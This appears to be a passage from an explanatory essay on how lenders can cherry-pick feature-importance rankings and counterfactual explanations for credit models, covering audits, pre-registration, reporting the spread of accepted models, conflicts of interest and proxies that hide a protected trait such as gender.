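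Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied how much cherry-picking an auditor can detect. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she were a man, an explanation that changes only one feature.

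They then simulated a provider who avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to the original case, an audit of ten cases exposed the deception. When the provider claimed to change as few features as possible, an audit of the same ten cases did not expose it. An audit of 100 cases found eight in which another explanation fit the stated rule better. A provider who can choose the rule after seeing the explanations can therefore often find one that justifies the choice, just as a lender can choose between Spearman's ρ and top-k agreement after seeing which model scores better on each.

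An auditor who reruns the provider's complete code can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not that the provider tried nothing else. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand, for example by having the provider declare its random seeds and by setting common standards for each industry.

### Fixing the choices in advance

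Pre-registration means recording an analysis plan, usually with a time stamp, before carrying it out. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted it to prediction in two stages, one before training and one before testing. A lender could extend their template to cover an expected ranking:

| Stage | What the lender records |
|---|---|
| Before training | The expected ranking, who supplied it and when |
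| | The explainer and its settings, the agreement metric and any k |
| | The rule for choosing the reference model, and the tolerance |
| | The model classes, ranges of settings, seeds and maximum number of models |
| | The claims that the result is meant to support |
| Before testing | The chosen model, and how many models the lender trained and accepted |
| | Every change to the plan, with the reason |

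Hofman and colleagues tried their template with six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to build a model of teenage depression. All but one saw clear value in the procedure. Several needed reminders to commit to one choice instead of listing options, and one later preferred a different way to fill in missing values but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, half described steps that would reuse the test data. The study shows that the procedure is workable, but without a comparison group it can't show how much bias the procedure prevents.

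A dishonest lender could still run the search first and register the plan afterwards. An independent party can make this harder by keeping the test outcomes secret until the lender submits a model. This protects the final loss and agreement scores, but the lender can still search the training data privately. Hofman and colleagues also gave the students training data with shuffled outcomes before the session, so they could inspect each variable without seeing what predicted depression. A lender could do the same for a credit officer who wants to look at the data before ranking the features.

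Sharma and colleagues think pre-registered plans could help if they cover the full range of models and settings that the automated software searches through. A plan that specifies "boosted trees" but leaves the settings open would still allow the kind of drift that Bensmail found.

### Reporting the spread

The lender should report the explanations of all accepted models, not only the chosen one. An invented disclosure might read:

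> We trained 400 models for accuracy and accepted 120 within a 5% tolerance. Their ρ with the expected ranking ranged from −0.10 to 0.82, with a median of 0.41. Payment history ranked first in 70 models, income in 35 and debt in 15. We chose the model with a ρ of 0.82 because it was the closest match. On new cases, its ρ was 0.76.

A reader can see that the match is unusual, that the lender sought it, and that payment history was not the top-ranked feature in 50 accepted models. A lender that used an agreement penalty should still report the spread for a separate pool of models trained only for accuracy.

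The spread depends on how the lender made the pool. Adding 200 near-copies of the chosen model would move the median towards that model, so the lender should count models with identical predictions once and describe how it varied the rest. A narrow spread may mean only that the models in the pool were too similar.

### Whose ranking it is

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that what counts as a good explanation depends on the goals and the people involved. The person who supplies a ranking may also benefit from it. A compliance manager may want postcode to rank last because that would make the lender easier to defend. A salesperson on commission may want income to rank first because high earners take larger loans. The lender should record each contributor's role and interest in the outcome, and also score the model against a ranking from someone with a different interest,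 such as a consumer advocate.

The contributor's approval of the finished model is not an independent check. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own researchers had judged machine explanations to be good when these highlighted the words they would have chosen, a tendency the paper calls explanation confirmation bias.

### Rankings that hide a protected trait

The conflict is most serious when the expected ranking puts a protected trait, such as gender or race, at the bottom. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied near-optimal models of COMPAS risk scores and found that some relied on race and sex while others did not rely on them at all. A defender of COMPAS could present only a model that ignores race and sex and claim that COMPAS ignores them too, and a critic could present one that relies on them, but neither model would establish how COMPAS itself works.

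A lender that wants its model to ignore gender has a legitimate reason to choose one that ranks gender last. But that model may use proxies for gender instead. Suppose 80% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants work part time. One model takes 10 points off every woman's credit score. Another ignores gender but takes 15 points off every part-time worker's score. The second model lowers women's scores by 12 points on average and men's by 3, so a gap of 9 points remains.

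In that model, part-time work might at least rank high enough for someone to notice. If the model instead takes off 3 points for each of five proxies, each matching part-time work in how common it is among women and among men, the gap is still 9 points. But every proxy may now rank near the bottom. The ranking would then match the compliance manager's expectations and describe the model correctly, yet give a false impression of how the model treats women.

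Tests of the explanation cannot reveal this problem, because the explanation is accurate. The lender has to compare approval rates for men and women, and the share of each group that it wrongly rejects, using gender records that are not given to the model. It can also shuffle the suspected proxies together to measure their combined importance. A gap between the groups does not prove discrimination, since they may differ in how often they repay, but the lender should investigate the gap and report it next to the feature ranking.
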